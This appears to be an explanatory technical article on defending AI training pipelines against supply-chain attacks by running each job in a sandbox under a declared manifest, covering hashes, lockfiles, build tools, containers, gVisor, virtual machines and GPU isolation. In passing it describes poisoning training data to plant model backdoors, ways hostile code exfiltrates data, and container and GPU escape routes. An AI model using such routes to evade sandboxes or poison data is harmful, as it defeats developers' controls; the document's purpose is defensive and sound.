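# Sandboxing AI training and data pipelines with declared input and output manifests

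## AI pipelines, their outside components and the idea of a declared manifest

AI developers build a model with a pipeline, a series of programs that collect data, clean it, train the model on it and test the result. A *job* is one run of one of those programs. Much of what a job executes or reads comes from outside the team that runs it. A *component* is anything from outside that a job relies on, such as a software package, a container image (a bundle of programs and system files), a dataset, a model file or an internet service. In a *supply-chain attack*, the attacker reaches the victim through a component that the victim chose to use.

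Sandboxing with declared manifests is one defence against such attacks. Engineers write a *manifest* for each job, which lists the inputs the job may read, the outputs it may write and the services it may contact. The job then runs in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that enforces the list. The defence is meant to limit what a bad component can do once it is in the pipeline, and does little to keep one out. It works much better against some kinds of damage than others.

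### Six jobs and what they depend on

One example is a team that trains a language model on web documents with a pipeline of six jobs. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) covers AI development stage by stage, and most of the outside components in this table are of the kinds it describes.

| Job | Work | Components from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Downloads documents and stores them in raw form | Web crawls and commercial data feeds; download and parsing packages; connectors to storage |
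| Enrich | Runs a classifier that scores each document for quality and labels its topic | A pretrained classifier file; a machine-learning framework; a container image; sometimes a hosted labelling service |
| Filter | Drops documents with poor scores and removes duplicates, which leaves the training set | Data-processing packages; published blocklists |
| Train | Fits the model to the training set and saves checkpoints (files of the model's weights) | A framework such as PyTorch; GPU drivers and communication libraries; a container image; often a pretrained starting model; a hosted experiment tracker |
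| Evaluate | Loads a checkpoint and runs test suites on it | A test harness such as HELM; public benchmark datasets |
| Report | Turns the scores into the summary that people read before they decide on a release | Plotting and document packages; the experiment tracker |

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, credits much of machine learning's rapid progress to shared tools, models and datasets, which save developers enormous amounts of time and money. But AI systems also include many outside components that nobody deliberately chose. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, each with documented production use, to cover every role in an AI system. The projects' own files declare 4,664 packages. Counting everything those packages depend on brings the total to 11,508. These indirect dependencies add nearly four lines of code for every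 line that an operator picks directly.

The six-job pipeline would need only part of that stack, which also covers serving a finished model to users. But the count leaves out the indirect dependencies of C and C++ projects, so it is too low for those. The order of magnitude matters more than the exact figure, because no team reads thousands of packages before running them.

### What a compromised component can do

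An operating system normally attaches permissions to a process and the account that runs it, without distinguishing between the packages inside the process. When a Python program imports a package, the package's code runs in the same process as the rest of the program, so it can open any file and connect to any address that the job can.

Model files can also carry code. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe how Pickle, a Python format commonly used to save models, lets a file execute arbitrary code when a program loads it. An engineer who opens a downloaded classifier to score some documents may therefore be running a stranger's code. An ordinary dataset, which contains no code and exploits no bug in the program that reads it, can do harm only through the results the job computes from it.

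Jobs usually also hold *ambient credentials*, which are keys and tokens that any code in a job can use merely because it runs there, such as a storage password in an environment variable. Attackers look for these, and early in 2026 a backdoored release of the LiteLLM package stole cloud credentials and other secrets. A job's files, connections and credentials together determine its *reach*, meaning the data, credentials, services and later jobs that code inside the job can read or influence if the job is compromised. If a team gives every job the same storage account, which is easy to do, the enrich job's reach includes every dataset and checkpoint the team owns.

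If an attacker slips code into a text-parsing package that enrich imports, that code can steal documents, model weights or credentials by sending copies out over the network.

Malicious code in a package can also spread to systems that never imported the package. It can use a cluster token to submit new jobs, or overwrite a shared file that a training job will load later.

The code can also tamper with results, for example by giving excellent quality scores to documents that the attacker wrote. The filter job then keeps those documents, and the model learns from them. This is *poisoning*, altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker may want to install a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In one experiment that Cesarano and Monperrus cite, contaminating 0.01% of the training data was enough to install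 one.

These categories are close to an old division in computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sorts violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification of it, and unauthorized denial of its use. Theft corresponds to release and tampering to modification. Spread has no separate category because it is a way to cause more of either. Denial of use would be a job that crashes or wastes GPU hours, which costs money but doesn't leak or corrupt anything.

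Smith and Ingram think attackers are becoming less interested in breaking in, moving through networks and taking data, and more interested in manipulating what AI systems output. This is a practitioners' judgement based on examples and their own experience, not a measured trend. If they are right, the shift is a problem for any defence that works by restricting access. The enrich job can score documents without a cluster token, other teams' data or a route to the internet, so it can be denied the access that theft and spread need. But an attacker can produce false labels with only the permission to write labels, which the job must have.

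### Least privilege and declared inputs

The argument for removing unneeded access goes back to the same 1975 paper. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking mainly of accidents and errors, but their reasoning also applies to attacks. As long as the sandbox holds, a compromised component can't reach anything that the job itself can't reach. Investigators also have fewer programs to audit when they suspect that someone has misused a privilege.

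Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, explains why a manifest lists what a job may do rather than what it may not. If an engineer forgets to list a file the job needs, the job fails, someone complains, and the engineer adds the file. With a list of forbidden files, the job could still access any file the engineer forgot to include, and probably nobody would notice. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and a team might well decide that a manifest isn't worth the trouble for some jobs.

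The aim of the sandbox is *confinement*, which Saltzer and Schroeder define in their glossary as letting a borrowed program have access to data while making sure that it cannot release the data. A package from a public registry is a borrowed program in this sense.

Software builders arrived at a similar arrangement for a different reason, which was to prevent accidents. Bazel is a tool that turns source code into finished programs through a series of steps. Its *Design Document* (2016) describes the idea of running each step's tools in an environment that contains only the input files its author declared. If a compiler reads an undeclared file and that file later changes, Bazel will treat an out-of-date result as current. Engineers call a job *hermetic* when its result depends only on its declared inputs. However, a sandbox that catches mistakes may be useless against an attacker. According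 to Bazel's documentation, its file sandbox does not hide the host machine, so a process that knows a file's full path can still read it.

A manifest designed for security might allow the enrich job to read one day's raw documents, one classifier file and one container image, and to write one file of labels, but not to contact anything. Before the job starts, the system places only the declared inputs where the job can read them, a step called *staging*. It also blocks *egress*, the network traffic leaving the sandbox. If the job needs the hosted labelling service, a trusted service called a *broker* can make a limited request on its behalf, so that the job holds neither the credential nor an open connection. The compromised parser can still read the documents it was going to see anyway and write false labels, but it finds no keys and has no open connection for sending data out.

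Researchers have built systems that go further and limit each package separately. *Classport* (2025), which identifies the packages executing inside a Java program, describes a policy that would grant network access to one version of one named web library and to nothing else in the program. *GoLeash* (2025) applies the approach to Go and lists earlier permission systems for Node.js, Java and Android. Per-package limits would help with the parser, which doesn't need network access even when the rest of the job does.

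Many systems that set permissions for each package work with only one language, while a training job mixes Python with C++ and GPU code. Limits on the whole job work with any language, but they are cruder because every package shares the job's permissions. Under either method, a parser that legitimately receives the documents can alter them. *NodeShield* (2025), which sets permissions for each package in Node.js server programs, treats any data that a program hands to a package as entrusted to that package.

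### Limiting access and recording it

The word "manifest" also has a weaker sense. Many manifests, and similar documents with other names, record what went into a piece of software or a model but do not restrict what it does while it runs.

The most familiar kind of manifest is the software bill of materials, or SBOM. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines it as "a nested inventory" of the elements that make up software. The current official standard is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published in July with partner agencies from many countries. A G7 working group adopted a version for AI systems, and *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes the benefits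 as transparency and traceability. A team with a perfect SBOM for its enrich job knows exactly which version of the parser it ran, but the SBOM does not stop that parser from reading the whole data store.

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane) describes VAMP, a Microsoft system from 2021 that verifies a pipeline's components as well as listing them. The creator of a dataset computes a cryptographic hash of its contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The creator puts the hash and a description of the dataset in a manifest, signs it, and either embeds it in the file or uploads it to a service that records it in a tamper-proof ledger. Software packages and containers get manifests in the same way. Before training, the model's developer verifies the signatures and recomputes the hashes. Afterwards,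 the developer creates a manifest for the new model that points to the manifests of everything that went into it.

VAMP's signature and hash checks catch a real attack, in which someone changes a dataset or package between signing and use. The paper also claims that if the hashes authenticate the datasets, software and model, "the system's integrity is assured". That does not follow if an object was already compromised when it was signed. If an attacker takes over a package maintainer's account and publishes a malicious release through the normal process, the signature is valid and the hashes match. The job then starts, and nothing in VAMP's design limits what the package may read, write or contact.

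A *provenance record*, which is a signed statement of which inputs, code and machine produced an output, also documents access but does not limit it. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who breaks into a developer's training machines and uses them to make a model with a backdoor. The model's provenance record is valid because the developer's machines did produce the model. Repeating the run and comparing hashes would not expose the attack either, because two honest training runs on the same machines give different weights.

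Provenance records are still useful. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported over a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion image-text pairs, and recommended that developers retire models trained on it where feasible. Nobody could do this automatically because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it, a link that good provenance records would have supplied.

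How well a record can substitute for a limit depends on whether the loss is reversible. Saltzer and Schroeder compare reliable detection without prevention to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where the thief gets the papers but the owner finds out. Detection may be enough for a tactical plan, which the owner can replace, and perhaps for a password if someone changes it fast enough. It isn't enough for model weights, because the owner can't recall a stolen copy.

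One document can combine both kinds of manifest. *NodeShield* adds the capabilities that each package may use to an SBOM, then enforces the combined manifest while the program runs. A job manifest can similarly borrow from VAMP and identify each permitted input by its hash, so that a swapped file never reaches the job.

### The assumed attacker

Declared manifests are meant to defend against an attacker who initially controls only one component. The attacker can run any code inside a job that loads that component, and it is prudent to assume they have read the manifest. They do not control the sandbox or the scheduler, the program that decides which jobs run, on which machines and under which manifest. This threat model does not cover a dishonest employee who writes manifests.

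Several jobs can share one component. If the enrich, train and evaluate jobs all start from the same container image, an attacker who controls the image begins inside all three.

*Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, by Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, maps eight points of attack on openly shared models, from an unauthorized change to source code to a modified upload or a compromised model hub. Most of these attacks leave a downstream team with a component that is not what it seems, and how the attacker did it matters little to that team. The exception is an attack on the training process itself. An attacker who got in through a package in the train job is still inside the sandbox, but a manifest cannot stop one who took over the machines from outside.

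*NodeShield* similarly assumes that an attacker may control any number of packages but not the language runtime, the package registry or the enforcement tool. Every defence has to run on something, so some such assumption is unavoidable, but it is a large one. In Cesarano and Monperrus's reference stack, the shared layer of container software, build systems and monitoring accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines in the chosen projects, and for most of the indirect dependencies. Sandboxes and schedulers belong to that layer. Saltzer and Schroeder advised keeping the protection mechanism small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line, because normal use will not reveal a flaw that opens an unwanted access path.

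## From manifest to running job, step by step

A manifest for the enrich job might look like this, in an illustrative format with the hashes cut short:

```yaml
job: enrich
image: enrich-tools@sha256:7be1…
command: score-documents
inputs:
  - name: raw-text-2026-10-05
    sha256: 41c9…
    path: /in/documents
  - name: quality-classifier-v3
    sha256: e07a…
    path: /in/classifier
output:
  path: /out/labels.parquet
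  max_size: 50 MB
network: none
time_limit: 3 hours
```

The container image holds the scoring program, the machine-learning framework and the text parser. The job writes its output to a Parquet file, a table format that, unlike Pickle, isn't meant to carry code.

The size limit saves disk space and also prevents a job from writing out a copy of all the documents. Labels for a million documents take about 22 MB if each label has a 16-byte identifier, a 4-byte score and a 2-byte topic code. A 50 MB limit leaves room for days with more documents, but it is too small for a full copy of them, at several kilobytes each.

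### What the hashes prove

This manifest uses SHA-256, which gives every file a 256-bit hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If a file's hash matches the manifest, the file contains the bytes that someone chose when they recorded the hash, regardless of which server delivered it.

As with VAMP's checks, a matching hash does not show that the bytes are harmless. If a manifest lists the hash of a backdoored classifier, the job will receive the backdoor every day. Fixing an input by its hash, called pinning, mainly protects against later changes. If an attacker takes over the parser maintainer's account tomorrow, the enrich job will keep using the old version.

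It also keeps using the old version after the maintainers fix a security bug. The software company Red Hat (2026), which pins the packages in the notebook images for its AI platform, advises teams to automate the renewal of their pins so that versions don't stay fixed indefinitely. But renewal can also bring in a malicious new release, so a team that accepts every renewal without reviewing it loses much of the protection that pinning provides.

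### Approving, resolving and fetching

Between the draft manifest and the finished label file there are seven steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Review and approval | A draft manifest that names the inputs | An approved manifest |
| Resolving | The names in the approved manifest | A hash for each input |
| Fetching | The hashes, and addresses to download from | Checked copies in the team's own storage |
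| Staging | The checked copies | A fresh sandbox with read-only inputs and an empty output folder |
| Execution | The staged sandbox | Whatever the job wrote |
| Collection | The contents of the output folder | One label file, with its own hash |
| Destruction | The sandbox and everything left in it | Nothing |

Three existing tools cover parts of this sequence. Bazel stages the inputs of each build step and collects its outputs. Nix, a package manager, does the same using a build description called a derivation, and keeps the results in a directory called the Nix store. Hermeto only fetches inputs, so that a later build can run without a network. All three are meant for building software, but data jobs, like build steps, read some files and write others, so much of the design carries over.

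Review works like code review. An engineer proposes the manifest, and a colleague asks why a scoring job needs each item. The colleague can judge how much access the manifest allows but not whether the components it lists are malicious, since nobody can tell that by reading a classifier's weights. No component is running during review, so a malicious one can gain access only if a person requests it. For example, a new release of the parser might crash without a network connection and print an error message that recommends allowing one. If an engineer in a hurry adds network access to the manifest, the reviewer has to notice that parsing text doesn't need it.

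The classifier and the image change rarely, so reviewers can approve their exact hashes. The raw text changes every day, so the team would approve a rule, such as "whatever the ingest job recorded for this date", and let software fill in the hash.

Names have to be resolved because whoever controls a name can make it point to something else. On Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, the owner of a model's repository can update its main branch at any time. One remedy is a table that maps each model name to a fixed revision, as in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry*. By default, the program stops with an error if a model isn't in the table. With the strict setting off, it logs a warning and loads whatever is on the main branch.

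For software packages, the equivalent table is a lockfile. A package manager identifies every package a program needs, including indirect dependencies, and records the exact version of each, often with hashes. The sample lockfile in *Prefetching package manager dependencies for hermetic builds*, part of the manual for the Konflux build platform, lists two SHA-256 hashes for one version of a Python package, since one release can consist of several files.

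A version number alone is a weaker pin than a hash, because a registry could serve different bytes under the same number. Hermeto requires an exact version for each package it fetches, but by default it doesn't require a hash. Nix makes a similar exception for code-hosting sites. If an engineer specifies a Git revision, Nix by default treats an archive from GitHub as fixed, which means trusting GitHub to send the right contents for that revision.

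Resolving packages can also be the first time a malicious package's code runs. Mock, which builds packages for Linux distributions, has an online step that records a lockfile and an offline step that builds from it. Some packages use their own scripts to find their dependencies, so Mock has to start the build program while it is still online. Teams should resolve packages like these in a sandbox too, on a machine with nothing worth stealing.

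The job has no network access, so a separate trusted process fetches the files, checks each one against its hash and saves it in the team's storage. *Prefetch Hugging Face models*, from the documentation of the workflow company Union.ai, describes this arrangement for models, with one step that copies a model into the user's own storage and registers it there.

The fetcher should not install or import what it downloads, because either step can run a component's code. Hermeto's developers aim for it never to execute arbitrary code, but Bazel's repository rules, which bring in outside dependencies, can run arbitrary code outside the sandbox. The software consultancy Tweag warned of this in 2022 in *How to keep a Bazel project hermetic?*, giving the example of rules for Python and JavaScript packages that may compile parts of a package during the fetch. A hostile package could then act with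 all the access of the fetching machine before the confined job starts.

Some packages download more files while they install, which fails when the network is off. Red Hat's engineers ran into this with a JavaScript package that fetches a search program. They published the search program as its own package, fetched it in advance and patched the installer to copy it. They also avoid fetching arbitrary files from URLs where they can. Such a file satisfies the rule against network access during the build, but it reaches the release checks as an opaque file instead of a package with a known type and origin.

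### Staging and running the job

During staging, the sandbox software creates a fresh environment and makes the inputs available read-only, so the job can't alter the stored copies. It should also recompute the hashes, so that the job stops instead of reading the wrong file if something went wrong in the fetcher or in storage. If staging includes unpacking an archive, an attacker can give a file in the archive a path that leads out of the target folder, and an unpacker that doesn't check paths can then overwrite something elsewhere on the machine.

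In Bazel, the job doesn't find undeclared files. VirtusLab's *Sandboxing*, a chapter in a consultancy's Bazel handbook, shows a build step that tries to read a configuration file missing from its list of inputs. The step fails with "No such file or directory", and the remedy is to declare the file. However, Bazel's most portable sandbox consists of links to the original files and doesn't make those files read-only. Nix comes closer to what the enrich job needs. A sandboxed Nix build has its own view of the file system, which contains its dependencies, a temporary directory, a few system files and any extra paths an administrator has added.

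The malicious parser first runs during execution. It can write false labels, hide other data among the labels up to the size limit, or waste three hours of machine time. It can also attack the sandbox, and its chances of success depend on the isolation technology.

Credentials can still get in through environment variables, the settings that a program inherits from whatever started it. Bazel has an option that copies a named variable from the engineer's session into build steps, and VirtusLab's *Hermeticity Settings* illustrates it with a cloud token. The enrich job should start with a fixed, minimal set of variables, regardless of what is set in the engineer's session.

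The line `network: none` should mean that the job has no network connection. Configuring the software inside the job to stay offline is weaker. The blog post *Hermetic docker images with Hugging Face machine learning models* recommends settings that stop Hugging Face's software from downloading models while a program runs. These settings help with trusted code, but hostile code can ignore them. Union.ai warns in *Networking* that hostile code can also bypass the proxies behind its list of permitted addresses. For untrusted code, it advises blocking the network completely and staging the data beforehand.

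### Collecting the output and destroying the rest

After the job ends, a trusted collector takes the label file and ignores everything else in the sandbox. An attacker may have chosen every byte in the output folder. For example, the parser could replace the label file with a symbolic link, a pointer to another file, that leads to a password file on the collector's machine. A collector that follows links would then store the passwords as labels. A safe collector therefore accepts only an ordinary file of the declared format and size. It computes the file's hash, which the filter job's manifest will then list as an input. These checks don't detect false labels in a valid file.

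The job's log usually leaves the sandbox too, so it is a second output even though the manifest doesn't list it. It needs limits on its size and on who can read it, for the same reasons.

Many systems also cache results under a hash of the job's declared inputs and settings, so that an identical job doesn't have to run again. If a saved result is wrong, everyone who shares the cache gets it. VirtusLab's *Hermeticity* contrasts this with a cache miss, which takes extra time. To avoid spreading bad results, a build configuration published by Google stops developers' own machines from uploading to the shared cache.

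Neither Bazel nor Nix includes the choice of sandbox in this hash. According to MyNixOS's reference page for *nix.settings.sandbox*, changing the setting will not trigger a rebuild. So a team that turns the sandbox on may keep using results it produced without one. This is probably tolerable if the team only wants to guard against accidents. A team that worries about attackers should clear the cache when it turns the sandbox on, or include the sandbox settings in the hash.

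In the destruction step, the sandbox software deletes the working files and kills every process that the job started. Otherwise, the parser can leave a program waiting for the next job on the machine. Bazel's Linux sandbox kills leftover processes, including ones that detached to run in the background. But Bazel can also use persistent workers, tools that stay running between build steps to save start-up time. These run outside the sandbox unless an engineer sets an option, so a compromised worker would still be running when the next step's files arrive.

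### What the tools enforce by default

The table shows what happens when a team installs each tool on Linux and changes nothing.

| | Network | Files that nobody declared | When the system can't support the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bazel | Open | Readable by full path, but not writable | Bazel switches silently to a weaker sandbox or to none |
| Nix | Blocked, except for steps with a declared output hash | Hidden | Nix runs the build without a sandbox |
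| Hermeto | Left to the tool that runs the build | Left to the tool that runs the build | Hermeto has no sandbox |

Bazel's developers allowed network access by default to work around a performance problem caused by a Linux kernel bug, as they explained in *Allow network access by default, unless a target has a "block-network" tag*. They later added a setting that reverses the default, announced in *Flag if networking is allowed or denied by default*. A `requires-network` tag can still restore access for an individual step, so reviewers have to look for that tag too. The setting has no effect on steps that run outside a sandbox, or on Windows. On macOS, a patch to version 7.4.0, *Temporarily allow network access in sandbox for macos*, opened the network for a while because of another bug.

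The silent fallback is a bigger problem for AI pipelines, which often run inside containers. Bazel's Linux sandbox relies on namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of files, processes and network. An ordinary Docker container blocks the system calls that create namespaces, so Bazel uses the portable sandbox, which can't isolate the network. Running the container in privileged mode restores the Linux sandbox but removes much of the container's own protection. Engineers can also request the Linux sandbox by name, which is better for a security boundary than a silent fallback because the build stops with an error on a machine that doesn't support it.

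Nix has stricter defaults on Linux, but by default it leaves sandboxing off on other systems and sets no time limit. It also makes an exception for downloads. If a step is a *fixed-output derivation*, meaning that the hash of its result is declared in advance, Nix gives it network access because Nix can check the result afterwards. That check protects whoever uses the result, but the step can still send out any data it can read, because the hash constrains only the file that comes back. A team that ran the enrich job this way would leave the documents open to theft.

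With Hermeto, the user has to turn the network off. Hermeto's *Usage* describes fetching the packages, making them available to a container build and running that build with `--network none`. This option requires version 1.28 or later of Buildah, the program that builds the image. In the manual's Python example, an earlier build installs system packages with the network on, and the offline build starts from the resulting image, so anything bad that arrived in the first build is also in the second. Hermeto can now fetch such system packages in advance too, and Red Hat does so for its images.

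Defaults matter because few people change them. In *On Build Hermeticity in Bazel-based Build Systems*, Zheng, Adams and Hassan (2024) recorded 150 million file operations while building 70 open-source projects with Bazel, and found that none of the projects was fully hermetic. Of the 11,325 packages used in the builds, 2,439 came from the host machine rather than from Bazel. The standard Python rules use the host's copy of Python, and only one of 13 projects had changed that. The standard Go rules download a fixed version of Go, and only one of 24 projects had switched to the host's copy. The study measured undeclared dependencies in ordinary builds and did not test attacks, but a reviewer of the declared inputs would not have seen any of the 2,439 host packages.

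### Hermetic, deterministic and reproducible

Bazel's developers could leave the network open because they mainly wanted hermetic builds, whose results depend only on declared inputs. The enrich job could read its declared inputs, compute the labels and also send the documents to a stranger, and it would still be hermetic because nothing undeclared affected the labels. Confinement, which limits what leaves the job, has to be enforced separately.

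A job is *deterministic* if the same inputs always give the same output. The enrich job can easily be hermetic without being deterministic, because a GPU may add numbers in a different order each time. This changes the rounding, so two legitimate runs produce label files with different hashes. A script that reads a blocklist on the host machine is not hermetic, but it is deterministic for a given blocklist, since it gives the same answer every time until somebody edits the list.

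*Reproducible* is a stricter standard for the whole set-up. Zheng and colleagues use the word for builds that produce identical outputs from the same inputs and build environment. In practice this requires a deterministic job, a complete list of its dependencies, and inputs that are still available when someone reruns it.

Not everyone distinguishes between these terms. Bazel's definition of a hermetic build system includes always returning the same output, while VirtusLab treats that as a separate requirement. Red Hat uses "reproducibility" to mean getting the same set of packages from the same lockfiles, which is a weaker guarantee than getting identical images.

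A malicious job can have all three properties. For example, a parser that always gives the attacker's documents a high score needs nothing undeclared and behaves the same way every time. Rerunning a reproducible job on an independent machine can reveal that the first machine altered the result, but not that the parser is bad, since both machines run the same one.

### What the scheme has to trust

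If the enrich job's parser is hostile, the limits in the manifest still hold as long as certain people and programs do their work properly:

- Whoever approves manifests can grant any access at all, by mistake or under pressure to get a job running. This includes whoever configures the sandbox. Nix's manual warns that making someone a trusted user is essentially equivalent to giving them full control of the machine.
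- The resolver decides which bytes a name stands for. If it records the wrong hash, every later check will confirm the wrong file.
- The fetcher handles hostile files while it has a network connection, and often a password for private sources. Checking the hashes again at staging means that nobody has to rely on the fetcher to deliver the right bytes, but an attacker who takes it over can still steal the password.
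- The scheduler has to run each job under its approved manifest. If it accepts a manifest from whoever submits the job, a compromised job with permission to submit others can write itself a more generous one.
- The sandbox, together with the operating system beneath it and the programs that stage and collect files, has to enforce every line. It is the only part on this list that runs hostile code by design, and if it fails, the parser can reach whatever the host machine can.

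## What enforces the boundary: processes, virtual machines, GPUs and credentials

Different parts of the system enforce different lines of a manifest. The operating system hides undeclared files, a firewall or the lack of a network card keeps the job offline, and the storage service controls what a credential can open. A hostile parser in the enrich job can escape through a flaw in any one of them.

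### Containers and the kernel they share

Most AI jobs run in containers. A running container is a group of ordinary Linux processes that the kernel, the core of the operating system, restricts. Namespaces isolate these processes, as in Bazel's Linux sandbox, and control groups cap the memory and processor time they can use. A filter called seccomp limits their system calls, the requests through which a program opens files, sends packets and does nearly everything else outside its own memory.

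For the enrich job, the container software can make the input folders read-only, add an empty output folder and provide no outside network connection. If the kernel has no bugs, this enforces the manifest. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, and the usual filter allows most system calls because ordinary programs need them. A bug in the kernel code that handles any of those calls may let the job escape its container.

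InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) describes a bug of this kind that became public in April. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a logic error that a 2017 optimisation introduced into the kernel's cryptography code. An unprivileged process can use it to change the kernel's in-memory copy of a file that the process doesn't own. All containers on the host share those copies, so one container can tamper with a privileged system program and take over the machine. The security firm Theori found the bug with an AI tool after about an hour of scanning.

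Read-only inputs don't stop Copy Fail because the bug bypasses file permissions. According to Schneier's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability*, the default seccomp profile in Kubernetes, a widely used container scheduler, doesn't block the system call involved. The file on disk doesn't change, so it still matches its hash. UCLA (2026) relayed reports of real attacks one day after the disclosure.

A week later a researcher published two related bugs, together called Dirty Frag, before any patch existed. Disabling one kernel module, the stopgap for Copy Fail, did not protect against them. Attackers also exploit old bugs. iThome's *容器逃逸*, a Taiwanese news page on container escapes, reports that CISA warned in June 2026 of attacks using CVE-2022-0492, a four-year-old flaw in control groups. Kaspersky had already seen it used in a supply-chain campaign.

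The security company Depthfirst says that containers are no longer a security boundary. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* quotes the company's count of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. That number overstates the danger, since the kernel's maintainers assign a CVE number to almost any fix that might affect security, and most of those bugs can't be used to escape a container. A well-configured container still stops a malicious package that only searches the disk for keys, but it is a poor defence against an attacker who wants a particular company's model weights and can obtain a kernel exploit.

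### Giving each job its own kernel

InfoQ quotes Casey Ellis of the security company Bugcrowd, who recommends gVisor or a small virtual machine such as Firecracker for untrusted code. Both put another kernel between the job and the host.

gVisor is an open-source sandbox from Google. As gVisor's *Security Model* explains, the host redirects the job's system calls to a process called the Sentry, which has its own implementation of them. The Sentry is written in Go, a language that rules out many memory errors. It still needs the host for some operations, but a seccomp filter restricts it to a short list of calls. A separate helper, the Gofer, opens files on its behalf. gVisor describes the Gofer as slightly more trusted than the Sentry, with slightly more privilege.

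If the parser tries Copy Fail in this sandbox, its request goes to the Sentry and never reaches the host's cryptography code. To escape, an attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry through a bug in its code, then find a second bug in the Gofer or in the few host calls that the Sentry can make. Host networking makes the second step easier by letting the Sentry create sockets on the host, as does directfs, a file-access mode that lets it open files there. gVisor also doesn't correct an overly permissive configuration, so if an engineer mounts the whole data store inside the sandbox, the parser can read all of it.

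A virtual machine runs a complete guest operating system, with its own kernel, on the processor's virtualization hardware. The host keeps the guest's memory separate and supplies virtual devices, such as a disk and a network card. Amazon Web Services (AWS) built Firecracker to run many small virtual machines safely on one host. It offers only a few virtual devices, and a companion program confines the Firecracker process with namespaces, control groups and seccomp.

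The enrich job could run in such a machine with its inputs on a read-only virtual disk, its output on a second disk and no network card. Copy Fail would still work inside the guest, but the attacker would gain control of a kernel that serves only this job. To reach the host, the attacker would need a bug in the virtual devices or in the host's virtualization code.

If the collector mounts the output disk directly, the host kernel has to interpret a file system that hostile code may have written, and a bug in the kernel's file system code would undo the isolation. It is safer to open the disk in another disposable virtual machine and copy out only the label file.

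gVisor's developers dispute the common assumption that virtual machines are always safer. They point out that device emulation in the host kernel can be more complicated than a simple system call, and that the supporting programs often run without a sandbox of their own. Firecracker's design largely answers the second complaint, and its short device list reduces the first. For CPU jobs, either option is a large improvement over an ordinary container, and the better choice will often depend on which one runs the team's software.

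Neither option reliably stops hardware side channels, which let code infer another program's data from traces left in shared hardware. gVisor's developers give the example of L1 terminal fault, a processor flaw that can expose one virtual machine's data to another on the same core. Patches help with particular flaws, but a team worried about side channels in general should keep untrusted jobs and valuable data on separate physical machines.

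### Why GPUs are harder to isolate

A training job needs a GPU, which programs control through the vendor's driver. The driver is a large body of code that runs partly in the kernel, where it has access to almost everything on the machine. In an ordinary container, the job sends commands directly to the host's driver. A CPU-only sandbox can leave the driver out.

NVIDIA disclosed 98 flaws in its GPU display driver on 30 September 2026 and rated 63 of them high severity, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). An update in May had fixed 14, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. Both totals cover Windows as well as Linux, and a training job on Linux could reach only some of the flaws, but one usable flaw would be enough to get from an ordinary container to the host.

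gVisor can run GPU jobs, but for them it relaxes its rule against passing system calls through. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes a component named nvproxy that copies the job's GPU commands and forwards them to the host's NVIDIA driver. It forwards only commands on a list, which the developers compiled by running many GPU programs. By default it allows computing and management functions but not graphics or video. A driver bug in an unlisted command therefore stays out of reach, while a bug in a command that PyTorch needs does not.

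gVisor also doesn't check the memory transfers that a job sets up between the GPU and the host. It continues to block most attacks on the rest of the kernel, which matters because a training job contains a great deal of code besides its GPU code. One practical problem is that each release of gVisor supports only certain driver versions, because NVIDIA can change the format of its commands. A team may find that an urgent driver fix is out before its version of gVisor supports it.

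With *device pass-through*, the host assigns a whole physical GPU to one virtual machine. The NVIDIA driver then runs in the guest's kernel, so a package that exploits the driver takes over only the guest. A hardware unit called the IOMMU confines the GPU's memory accesses to the guest's memory. A misconfigured IOMMU or a bug in the virtualization software would break the isolation.

The card is another weak point. An attacker who controls the guest's driver can manipulate the hardware more directly than an ordinary program can, and anything left in the card's memory or firmware might affect the next job. The operator should therefore reset the card between jobs and check its firmware. Firecracker's developers left GPU pass-through out of the original design, so teams generally use a larger program such as QEMU, which exposes more code to the guest. Pass-through still suits the train job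 well, because large training runs usually occupy every GPU in a machine and so don't need to share cards with other jobs.

Smaller jobs, such as scoring documents, may need only part of a card. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides some cards into up to seven partitions, each with its own memory and processing units. Partitioning protects jobs from one another better than having them take turns on the card. It does less to protect the host, because containers on different partitions still send commands to the same driver. gVisor doesn't expose the device files that MIG uses to control access, so a team can't simply combine the two. Cybersecurity Help also lists a flaw, CVE-2026-24197, that could let a local user corrupt data or hang the GPU while someone is reconfiguring its partitions.

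NVIDIA's vGPU software instead shares a card among virtual machines. Its Virtual GPU Manager runs on the host and handles requests from every guest, including hostile ones. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) records a bug that let a malicious guest overflow a buffer in the manager and perhaps run code there. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24201* (2026) records another memory error in the same program, and the September 2026 disclosures included a critical vGPU flaw. It is safer to run untrusted code on a whole card than on a shared one.

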